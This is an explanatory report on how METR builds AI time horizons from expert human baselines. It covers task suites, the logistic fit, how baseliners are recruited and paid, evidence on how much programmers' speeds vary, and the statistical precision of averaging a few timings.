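# Expert Human Baselines for Software, Research Engineering and Computer-Use Tasks

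## What an expert baseline measures and how it becomes a time horizon

An expert baseline records how long a skilled person took on a task that AI systems also attempt, and what score the work earned. Evaluators collect these records because a benchmark score ("the model solved 62% of the tasks") has no natural unit, while almost anyone understands an hour of skilled work. The best-known figure built on such records is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published for leading AI models since March 2025. Very roughly, it is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model gets right half the time.

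One of METR's tasks is to speed up a Python program for backtesting, which means replaying past trades to see how a strategy would have done. The program must run about 30 times faster, using custom CUDA kernels (small routines that run on a graphics processor), and still do everything it did before. METR puts the task's length at eight hours.

An evaluator can use a human attempt at that job in two ways. The first is to measure the job's difficulty by how long the engineer needed. An agent that reaches the 30-fold speed-up has then done an eight-hour task, whether it ran for twenty minutes or two days. The second is to give the agent and the engineer the same number of hours and compare how fast their programs run. If the agent reaches a 35-fold speed-up and the engineer a 60-fold one, the agent has completed an eight-hour task by the first measure but lost to the engineer by the second.

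Time horizons use people almost entirely to measure how difficult tasks are. A *human baseline* is a person's recorded attempt at a task, with its duration and score, and a *baseliner* is the person the evaluator hired or assigned to make it. An *agent* is an AI model together with the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. The *success threshold* is the score above which an attempt counts as a success. *Task length* always means a human duration, and in METR's work it is usually the geometric mean of the successful baselines, an average taken on logarithms. If one baseliner finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean treats half and double the typical time as equally far from it, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise the ordinary average.

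### Three suites, from one second to thirty hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks from three suites. A suite is a whole set of tasks that an evaluation uses, and similar tasks within a suite form families.

HCAST supplied 97 of the tasks, which cover varied software work and take from one minute to 30 hours. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts one data format into another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Every HCAST task with a continuous score has a target that the baseliner tries to reach, and the same target is the agent's success threshold.

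RE-Bench supplied only seven difficult machine-learning research engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours. SWAA (software atomic actions) supplied the remaining 66, which are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One three-second example is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" or "run.md".

The same scale covers three-second quiz questions and a day of engineering. METR wrote the short questions, called the SWAA tasks, because models from before 2023 fail at nearly everything longer, and a trend line back to 2019 needs tasks those models can sometimes do. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues describe the rest of the scale by the value of the work. Ten minutes is enough for the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package.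 The shortest task that could stand alone as economically relevant work takes about an hour, and eight-hour tasks amount to valuable projects.

These lengths draw on more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours of human work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks were therefore left out of the geometric means. METR had no usable baselines for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks take.

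RE-Bench does not fit the scheme neatly because its tasks have no completion time to average. A baseliner can keep improving the score until time runs out. METR instead set the task length at eight hours, which is really a time limit, and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

METR enlarged the collection in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, counts 228 tasks in 79 families in this version.

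### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six in METR's later practice), and each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then gives every task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family. Nine near-identical tasks weigh a third each, so the family counts as three tasks and not nine. What remains is a long table of task lengths and outcomes, to which METR fits a curve for each agent:

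$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the task length, which comes from the human baselines, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates *h* and β. *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, because when a task's length equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms because task lengths range from seconds to days, and a step from one hour to two should count the same as a step from one minute to two.

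Suppose an invented agent has these success rates at four task lengths:

| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success shrink by a factor of three. That regularity is exactly what the formula assumes, since it is equivalent to saying that the natural logarithm of the odds equals β(log *h* − log *t*), a straight line when plotted against log *t*. (Real success rates scatter around the line, and the regression finds the best compromise.)

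The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the odds of success are even, which here is 4 hours. With length measured in base-2 logarithms, β is the drop in log-odds per doubling of length. A task four times longer is two doublings longer and lowers the agent's log-odds by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so β is about 0.55. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. At 0.55 per doubling, reaching 1.39 requires a task about 2.5 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or 5.75 times shorter. The 80% horizon is therefore about 42 minutes.

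The gap between 4 hours and 42 minutes is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two grew at nearly the same rate. The gap depends entirely on β. A second agent with the same 4-hour horizon and a β of 1.1 would have an 80% horizon of 100 minutes, and would complete only one in ten 16-hour tasks. Agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in reliability, but it is less clear whether real agents differ in β. When Nguyen and Fithian forced all agents to share a single β, the curves predicted held-out results better on eleven of twelve measures, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in β is noise.

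Nguyen and Fithian also used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line and found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects how to interpret earlier models' progress through the 2-to-30-minute range. It matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above that range, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

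"Half the time" could mean that an agent always solves half of all tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for a particular two-hour task, the 50% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about which third the task falls in.

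### What a horizon is not

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long baseliners take, and the agent's own running time is not part of the formula. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

Repeating a task also does not make it longer. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR reserves long lengths for work whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

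An eight-hour horizon applies to the kinds of tasks and people METR measured, not to everything a professional does in a working day. METR's baseliners start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and are slower than someone who knows the code. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

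Evidence from actual workplaces points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including the two that lead its own capability index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, measured the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those multiples deserve some caution because the METR-style horizons are estimates converted from models' scores on Epoch's index, rather than METR's own measurements. Still, conversion error seems unlikely to explain a factor of 30 or 40, and one would expect a suite of tidy, self-contained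 tasks to produce a gap in that direction.

### Where the measurements stand

The method became famous for a doubling time that is now out of date. Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, at 110 minutes, and lay above the trend line, an early hint that growth had sped up. Some press accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give the original doubling time as four months, which was METR's tentative figure for 2024 alone. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI given how long they take humans, every model's measured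 horizon is too long, but the doubling time hardly changes.

Finding where a curve crosses 50% requires tasks that the agent fails, and during 2026 the suite ran short of them as models improved. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and less than two months later called the January software forecasts much too conservative. The suite also had few human timings for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and had estimated the rest. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16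 hours were unreliable with that suite.

The replacement came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the new suite adds tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 had kept doubling every 207 days, the longest time horizon would have been about 13 hours by the time of the update. That is well short of a working week, which is consistent with the faster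 rate, but the check is rough because the suites differ.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase every year, compared with a little more than threefold for the original paper's seven months. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This makes the time horizon levels less certain than they were early on, when baseliners had timed most of the tasks.

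METR also tested the models on work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI said in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

The newest check on the trend, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), dated 29 November, reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed considerably more.

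## Who counts as an expert: recruiting and paying the people who are timed

ErnestScribbler found that horizons change a good deal when the human times behind them are uncertain, so it matters who is timed. METR describes its baseliners as experts, which can mean people trained in the field, people who regularly do that kind of task, or the best people anyone could hire. Each group would take a different amount of time to do the same task.

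In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein gave the example of writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a data file of 50 or 100 rows. He estimated that this would take an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and 15 to 30 minutes for someone more junior who has the training but not the practice. The same script could therefore count as a five-minute task or a half-hour task, depending on whom the evaluator timed. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) expects top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, to be faster than its own baseliners, and says that different conventions about human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

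The groups probably differ most on tasks that depend on special knowledge. One METR task uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The goal is to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Someone who knows the published attacks on MD5 has to pick the right one and adapt it, while a good security engineer who has never studied them must first find and understand them. Rein believed that METR had only estimated this task's length.

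As Rein explained it, METR's rule is to time people who would naturally do such a task at work and have a reasonable amount of expertise in the area. Passers-by don't do these jobs, so timing them would provide little information about real work. Filan objected that timing only people with the relevant expertise can hide differences in difficulty. For people who know how, solving an easy differential equation takes a couple of minutes, as does multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, but the equation is surely harder in some sense.

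Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure of difficulty. Many benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models do very well on those while failing at mundane jobs with many steps. METR intends the time a competent person takes to reflect something closer to the number of actions a task needs. I think this choice is defensible, but it works only if the baseliners are competent at the task they are given. If they have to learn the subject while being timed, the task's length includes study time, and AI models, which have absorbed most of the published literature, can skip much of that study. Poorly matching baseliners to tasks would therefore make estimates of models' time horizons too long.

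### METR's contractors

For HCAST, a suite of varied software tasks, METR hired outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these recruits had about five years of relevant experience on average, with somewhat more among the software engineers, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critical essay in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the HCAST paper on recruitment. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from a top-100 university, so a recent graduate could qualify on the degree alone. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts.

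METR tried to match people to tasks in their own field, but the HCAST paper acknowledges that baseliners sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to do port forwarding (routing network traffic from one port to another). Someone who did that every week would not need to look it up. Removing a quarter of the time from a one-hour baseline would shorten it to 45 minutes.

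Baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Reviewers threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The ban keeps AI help from shortening the human times, but what those times represent changes as programmers' habits change. A programmer who has worked with an AI assistant for two years may well be slower without one than the same programmer was in 2023.

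RE-Bench, the suite of eight-hour research engineering tasks, drew on the same pool but allowed AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores, which set the threshold an agent must reach. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the time-horizon method to other machine-learning tasks, uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. It notes that people with AI help would finish sooner, so the same agent would have a shorter time horizon if they were the reference.

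For HCAST, METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Each baseliner who succeeded at a task received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest successful baseliner also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

### Staff timings for the shortest tasks

METR timed its own employees on SWAA, the suite of single-step tasks that take seconds. Its usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for a two-second task, so METR built a web app to time these tasks. The clock started after the employee had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Between them, employees attempted each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times. They could give only one answer per attempt at a multiple-choice question, to discourage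 guessing, but could keep trying to fill in a blank until they got it right or skipped it.

The short and long tasks differ in both who was timed and how the time was measured. An HCAST time includes reading the instructions, and on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes the recorded baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time on that or on working out how to submit. A ten-minute HCAST task may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of work. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in agents' success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones, and the difference in how time was measured may contribute to it. This matters mainly for models from before 2023, whose horizons fall in that range.

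### What one long baseline costs

The table uses HCAST's pay rates to estimate roughly what a longer task would cost if the attempt succeeded and took the average time. It leaves out the bonus for being fastest. The last column uses an illustrative rate of $300 an hour for a leading specialist.

| Length of attempt | Wages at $50–100 an hour | Wages plus success bonus | Wages at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
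| 8 hours | $400–800 | $600–1,200 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | $2,000–4,000 | $3,000–6,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 hours | $10,000–20,000 | $15,000–30,000 | $60,000 |

One successful attempt is a weak basis for estimating a task's length, and about half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. At HCAST rates, three successful baselines of a 200-hour task, plus three failed attempts that also ran the full time, would cost $75,000 to $150,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $2.25 million to $4.5 million. All 2,529 hours of human work behind the 2025 paper would cover only twelve attempts at 200-hour tasks.

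Recruiting people who have enough time may be harder than paying them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that a single 160-hour baseline would cost $8,000 or more and doubts that METR could find experienced programmers to do it, since many would have to quit their jobs. A programmer who kept their job and worked ten hours a week would need 20 weeks to finish a 200-hour task. If the time horizons of the best models double every 3.6 months, they would more than double in that time.

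METR also originally paid baseliners for only up to eight hours per task, well short of such lengths. That helps explain why it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) says that it estimates a task's time when it asked nobody to attempt the task, when nobody chose to, or when nobody succeeded. In the same note, METR counts five RE-Bench tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. If those are the five long tasks with human times, METR had not measured a completion time for any task of eight hours or more, because RE-Bench's eight hours are a time limit.

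### Hourly pay and a narrow network

Witkin thinks the HCAST baselines are too flawed to support any conclusion. METR drew the baseliners from its own circle and timed only about three per task (between three and four, excluding tasks that had only estimates), which Witkin considers no basis for claims about how long "humans" take. Witkin also objects to how they were paid, because people on an hourly wage earn more by working slowly, most professional software engineers are on salaries, and only the fastest baseliner on each task got a bonus for speed.

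Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Finishing in four hours earns $480 with the success bonus, and finishing in six earns $640, so on this task alone Witkin is right that working slowly pays more. But if more tasks are waiting, a baseliner can finish three in twelve hours at the normal pace and earn $1,440, or two at the slow pace and earn $1,280. The fastest baseliner, finishing in three hours, would earn $720 on a single task.

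METR's contractors do seem to have had other tasks waiting. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to better-paid tasks, which is nearly the opposite of Witkin's worry. Hourly pay may still have slowed some people down, but the recordings and the eight-hour limit limited this more than Witkin implies.

Recruiting from METR's network may even have the opposite effect from the one alleged. Graduates of leading universities who know METR's staff are probably quicker than the average professional, which would make both the task lengths and the horizons too short. Nobody has measured either effect. A commenter on the essay suggested that Witkin predict how much faster a differently paid group would be, and ask METR or another group to test the prediction. A test on short tasks would be cheap, since three new baselines on each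 of twenty one-hour tasks would cost $4,500 to $9,000 at HCAST rates.

METR gave Transformer no comment before the essay appeared, but its publications answer parts of it. METR says on its results page that it asks baseliners to work as quickly as possible. It also accepts that their lack of context probably makes its task lengths too long. Witkin's most striking evidence is that METR's own engineers fixed problems in their code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. The contractors lacked the engineers' knowledge of the code, so this comparison also reflects missing context and reveals little about their skill. On skill itself, METR concedes in its January note that its choices were judgement calls and says that consistency mattered most.

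Motivation matters far more when agents are compared with the baseliners' success rates, as some writers outside METR have done. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for that comparison, although METR plays down its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Under this comparison, an agent's horizon is the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how fragile the result can be. If well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The author replies that the estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026. METR's own horizons don't use human success rates in this way, so poor motivation affects them only through the task lengths.

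### Stronger people on harder tasks

METR defends the trend mainly by arguing that an error common to every task, such as baseliners always taking twice as long as a true expert, leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues argue that their broad forecast would hold even with absolute errors of a factor of ten. The main defence fails, however, if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

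If METR timed ordinary professionals on its easy tasks and leading specialists on its hard ones, it would understate the length of the hard tasks relative to the easy ones. A task that takes a specialist ten hours might take an ordinary professional thirty, but the suite would list it as a ten-hour task. As agents progressed from the easy tasks to the hard ones, they would appear to improve more slowly than if the same kind of person had been timed on both, and the estimated doubling time would be too long.

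This can happen unintentionally. METR averages only successful attempts, and the people who succeed on a hard task are likely to be the stronger ones. Very long tasks also tend to need specialists because few other people could finish them. An evaluator who recruits better people for a new, harder suite and then combines its results with the old ones would introduce the same distortion where the two suites meet.

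Witkin applies the same reasoning to argue that METR's growth rate is too fast. In Witkin's view, the baseliners often worked outside their speciality, which slowed them only a little on short tasks but a lot on long ones. Specialists would reduce the times on long tasks most, which would lengthen the measured doubling time. Using specialists only on the hard tasks would compress the scale, as in the example above, but using them on every task would keep it consistent. The right doubling time therefore depends on whether the reference person is a specialist or a competent generalist, and an evaluator has to use the same one for every task.

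METR's records could show whether its stronger baseliners got the harder tasks, because about 140 people made roughly four attempts each and one could compare the same person's speed across tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the only bias that could change the doubling time and that the reanalysis could not test, and has asked METR for the data.

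## How much skilled programmers differ in speed

Baseliners who know a field equally well still take different amounts of time on the same task, and METR averages only a few of them per task. The reliability of a task length therefore depends on how much skilled people vary. According to software folklore, a "10x programmer" works ten times as fast as colleagues. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, counts a tenfold difference between equally experienced programmers among the field's best-replicated results. The claim goes back to a twelve-person experiment designed to compare two ways of using a computer.

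### The experiment behind the 10x programmer

In the 1960s many programmers handed in a job and waited hours for the output. Time-sharing, where several people work at terminals connected to one machine, was new and expensive. System Development Corporation, a California company, wanted to know whether it saved programmers enough time to be worth the cost.

In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant gave two problems to 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience. One program had to evaluate algebraic equations typed at a terminal, and the other had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. Each programmer debugged one of the programs online and the other offline, under a simulated batch system that took two hours to return each result. Debugging time ran from when the program compiled without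 serious errors to when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. A companion experiment used nine trainees.

Debugging was faster online, but Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between programmers might matter more in practice. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. The researchers were mostly worried about the slowest programmers. They wrote that one poor performer could use as much time as five, ten or twenty good ones, and they wanted tests to screen such people out.

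*Programmer Variability* (Dickey, 1981) traces how the number spread. A panellist mentioned it at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, and the trade press and then textbooks repeated it. Fred Brooks used the experiment in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The "10x engineer"*). He gave the average ratio of best to worst as about 10 to 1, and suggested that a programmer on $20,000 a year might well be ten times as productive as a lower-paid one. Brooks was using a finding about how slow the slowest programmers were to support a claim about how good the best were.

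### Why 28 to 1 misleads

Dickey went back to the original data and found that the ratio compared a programmer who took 170 hours, writing in machine language and debugging offline, with one who took six hours using a high-level language at a terminal. Debugging time also included waiting for the computer, so thirty offline runs would have added 60 hours regardless of the programmer's skill.

After allowing for these differences, Dickey put the range between programmers at only 5 to 1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, got 14 to 1 by separating the online and offline groups, and 9.5 to 1 after also removing the people who had used machine-level code. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, reports an average of about 4 to 1 among groups of four or five people who did the same task in the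 same environment. The corrected figures differ partly because each is based on a different group of people, and the groups are so small that one unusually slow programmer largely determines the ratio.

Timing more people does not rescue the best-to-worst ratio, because it keeps growing with the size of the group. Suppose that times on a task are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that one standard deviation is a factor of 2. About two-thirds of people then finish in between half and double the typical time. Among three such people, the slowest typically takes about 3 times as long as the fastest. Among 12 the ratio is about 10, among 100 it is about 32, and among 500 it is about 67. The spread of skill is identical in all four cases. (The same effect makes the fastest of many competitors in a hacking contest a poor guide to a typical expert's time.)

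### Comparing the slower and faster halves

Prechelt addressed this by splitting a group into a slower and a faster half and dividing the slower half's median time by the faster half's. In the log-normal example, this ratio is about 2.5 however many people take part. Prechelt also collected much more data than anyone had before, with 1,491 timings of 614 people on 61 tasks from software engineering experiments.

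The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, although the gap was wider when people wrote programs from scratch. The median time of the slowest quarter was typically 2 to 3 times that of the fastest quarter, and rarely more than 4 times. The tasks in the 1968 experiment had ratios of 2.4 to 7.2 between the slower and faster halves, so even the corrected data are unusual. A ratio of 2 between the halves corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of about 1.7.

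These experiments probably understate the spread among professionals, since most participants were computer science students with similar training. Few experiments made everyone continue until the program was correct, so some people saved time by doing worse work. Prechelt found no sign that the proportional spread grew with task length, which is encouraging for anyone who times long tasks, though nearly all the tasks were far shorter than METR's longest.

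Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister tested professional programmers in what they called coding war games. According to Prechelt, in their 1984 study they gave the same task to 166 developers from 35 organisations, who worked under very different local conditions. The slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. *No Silver Programmers* (2008) cites figures from the games that put the best performers at about three times the median and ten times the worst. The reported difference is therefore about twofold, threefold or tenfold, depending on which programmers one compares.

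The games also suggest that experience is a poor guide to speed. Coding Horror's *Skill Disparities in Programming* quotes DeMarco and Lister's finding that people with ten years' experience did no better than people with two. Only those with less than six months in the programming language did worse than the rest. If that holds for METR's tasks, baseliners hired with about five years' experience are probably competent, but their experience is little indication of how fast they are.

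In 1980, Bill Curtis, a psychologist who studied programmers, repeated the 1968 ratio as 25–30 to 1, and Dickey criticised this in the letter. Curtis published separate evidence in the same issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. He gave 60 professional programmers a debugging task he considered simple, according to Coding Horror. Prechelt plotted the times of two groups of 27 people from Curtis's article and found a long tail of slow finishers in both. One group's times may also have had two peaks, which Prechelt thought could mean that people had used two different methods.

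Two peaks in completion times would make a baseline hard to interpret. If half the people see a shortcut and finish in one hour while the others take four, the geometric mean is two hours, even though nobody took that long. Three baselines are too few to show whether the times have two peaks.

### How much of the difference belongs to the person

Someone who finishes first on one task may be a fast programmer or may just have had a good day. Telling which requires observing the same people on several tasks. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, did this with records from a course that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had taught, mostly to people from industry. Of the 3,800 students who took it between 2000 and 2006, Nichols selected the 494 who wrote in C and finished all ten assignments. Everyone did the same assignments, which normally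 took two to six hours each.

On a single assignment, the slowest student took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. This ratio is larger than 28 to 1 but slightly smaller than the log-normal example predicts for a group this size. The middle half of the students took between 0.6 and 1.25 times the average time.

Nichols then ranked the 494 students on each assignment. The gap between a student's best and worst rank averaged 249 places, about half the range. In all, 482 students beat the average time at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. Nichols could say with confidence only that the top 5% of students belonged in the top 20%. He concluded that about half the variation in effort was within individuals rather than between them.

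In an interview for Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols added that some of the slowest students were managers who had not programmed for a while, so the slowest times exaggerate the differences between working programmers. On the other hand, some of the variation within a person, which Nichols attributes to good and bad days, must reflect what that person was good at, because each of the ten assignments was a different program. One of the later assignments, for example, involved matrix algebra. Such differences between people are lasting, though limited to certain kinds of work.

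Jørgensen reanalysed the same records using logarithms and attributed 37% of the variance to variation within individuals. The share was 36% among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals who each did five tasks averaging 4 to 12 hours. The rest came from lasting differences between people. The standard deviations, expressed as factors, are as follows:

| Group | Lasting differences between people | All variation on one task |
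|---|---|---|
| 20 Norwegian professionals, 5 tasks | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 494 course students, 10 tasks | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Among the course students, even a factor of 1.6 implies that a programmer faster than 90% of the group is consistently about 3.3 times as fast as one faster than only 10%. A lasting tenfold gap, however, would separate roughly the fastest one in 140 from the slowest one in 140. Nichols's totals are consistent with this. Over all ten assignments, the slowest of the 494 students took about 17 times as long as the fastest, but half the group fell within a factor of 2 of each other.

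The best evidence for a larger difference comes from a workplace. Jørgensen cites a 2012 study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, ten times as many per person as the rest. But some of the programmers did not work on the application full time, and their tasks differed, so the count reflects hours and assignments as well as speed.

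Large differences in speed on a single task are well established, and evaluators should expect them. There is much weaker evidence that some programmers are ten times faster than their ordinary colleagues at everything. That evidence comes mostly from comparing the fastest and slowest members of a group, or from workplace counts that depend on more than speed.

### How precise an average of three attempts is

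METR takes the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. For log-normal times, the geometric mean estimates how long the median person would take. Averaging the logarithms of *n* independent times divides their standard deviation by √*n*. If one standard deviation of individual times is a factor *s*, the standard error of the geometric mean, also expressed as a factor, is

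$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln s}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With *s* = 2, ln *s* is 0.693, and three attempts give exp(0.693/√3), or about 1.5. The table shows the results for a task that takes the median person four hours.

| Successful attempts | Standard error, as a factor | Where 95% of estimates would fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 15.6 hours |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 10.5 hours |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 to 8.8 hours |
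| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 to 6.1 hours |

Most of METR's tasks belong in the upper rows. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. At the failure rate on METR's longer tasks, about two of those would succeed. METR treats a task's length as measured if at least one attempt succeeds.

The spread in METR's own data is also close to a factor of 2. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise its task lengths by about 25%. For log-normal times, the ordinary average exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, so a 25% increase gives σ ≈ 0.67, or a factor of 1.95. The true spread is probably somewhat wider, because the two averages are closer when each task has only a few timings. If every task had three, the same 25% would imply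 a factor of about 2.3.

That is more than the 1.6 to 1.8 in Jørgensen's data, although METR averages only successes, which should make its spread narrower. This effect was strong in a group of 100 developers that Jørgensen studied. Only 15 completed the hardest task acceptably, and among them the developer at the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as fast as the one at the 10th. METR's wider spread may come from the baseliners who worked outside their speciality.

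The table also slightly understates the risk of bad luck. Korenblit fitted several distributions to METR's raw human timings and found that one with heavier tails predicted them better than a log-normal, which means that very unusual attempts, especially very slow ones, are more common than a log-normal allows. Suppose two baseliners finish a task in four hours and a third takes 32. The geometric mean is eight hours, twice what two of the three needed. The median would still be four, but a median doesn't reduce the effect of an outlier when there are only two successes.

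Evaluators could reduce the noise without paying for more hours by having each person do more of the tasks. When different people time two tasks, the ratio of the task lengths depends on the people as well as the tasks. With the variances Jørgensen found for the course students, the standard error of that ratio is a factor of 2.3 if a different person times each task once, and 1.7 if the same person times both. But all the lengths would then depend on the habits of a small group, and few people are competent at everything in METR's suite.

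Reducing the standard error of one task's length to 10% would take 53 successful baselines, which for an eight-hour task would cost about $32,000 to $64,000 in wages and success bonuses at HCAST rates. Time horizons need much less precision for each task because independent errors partly cancel across a suite. Some error remains, however, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* acknowledges that its uncertainty intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as exactly known.

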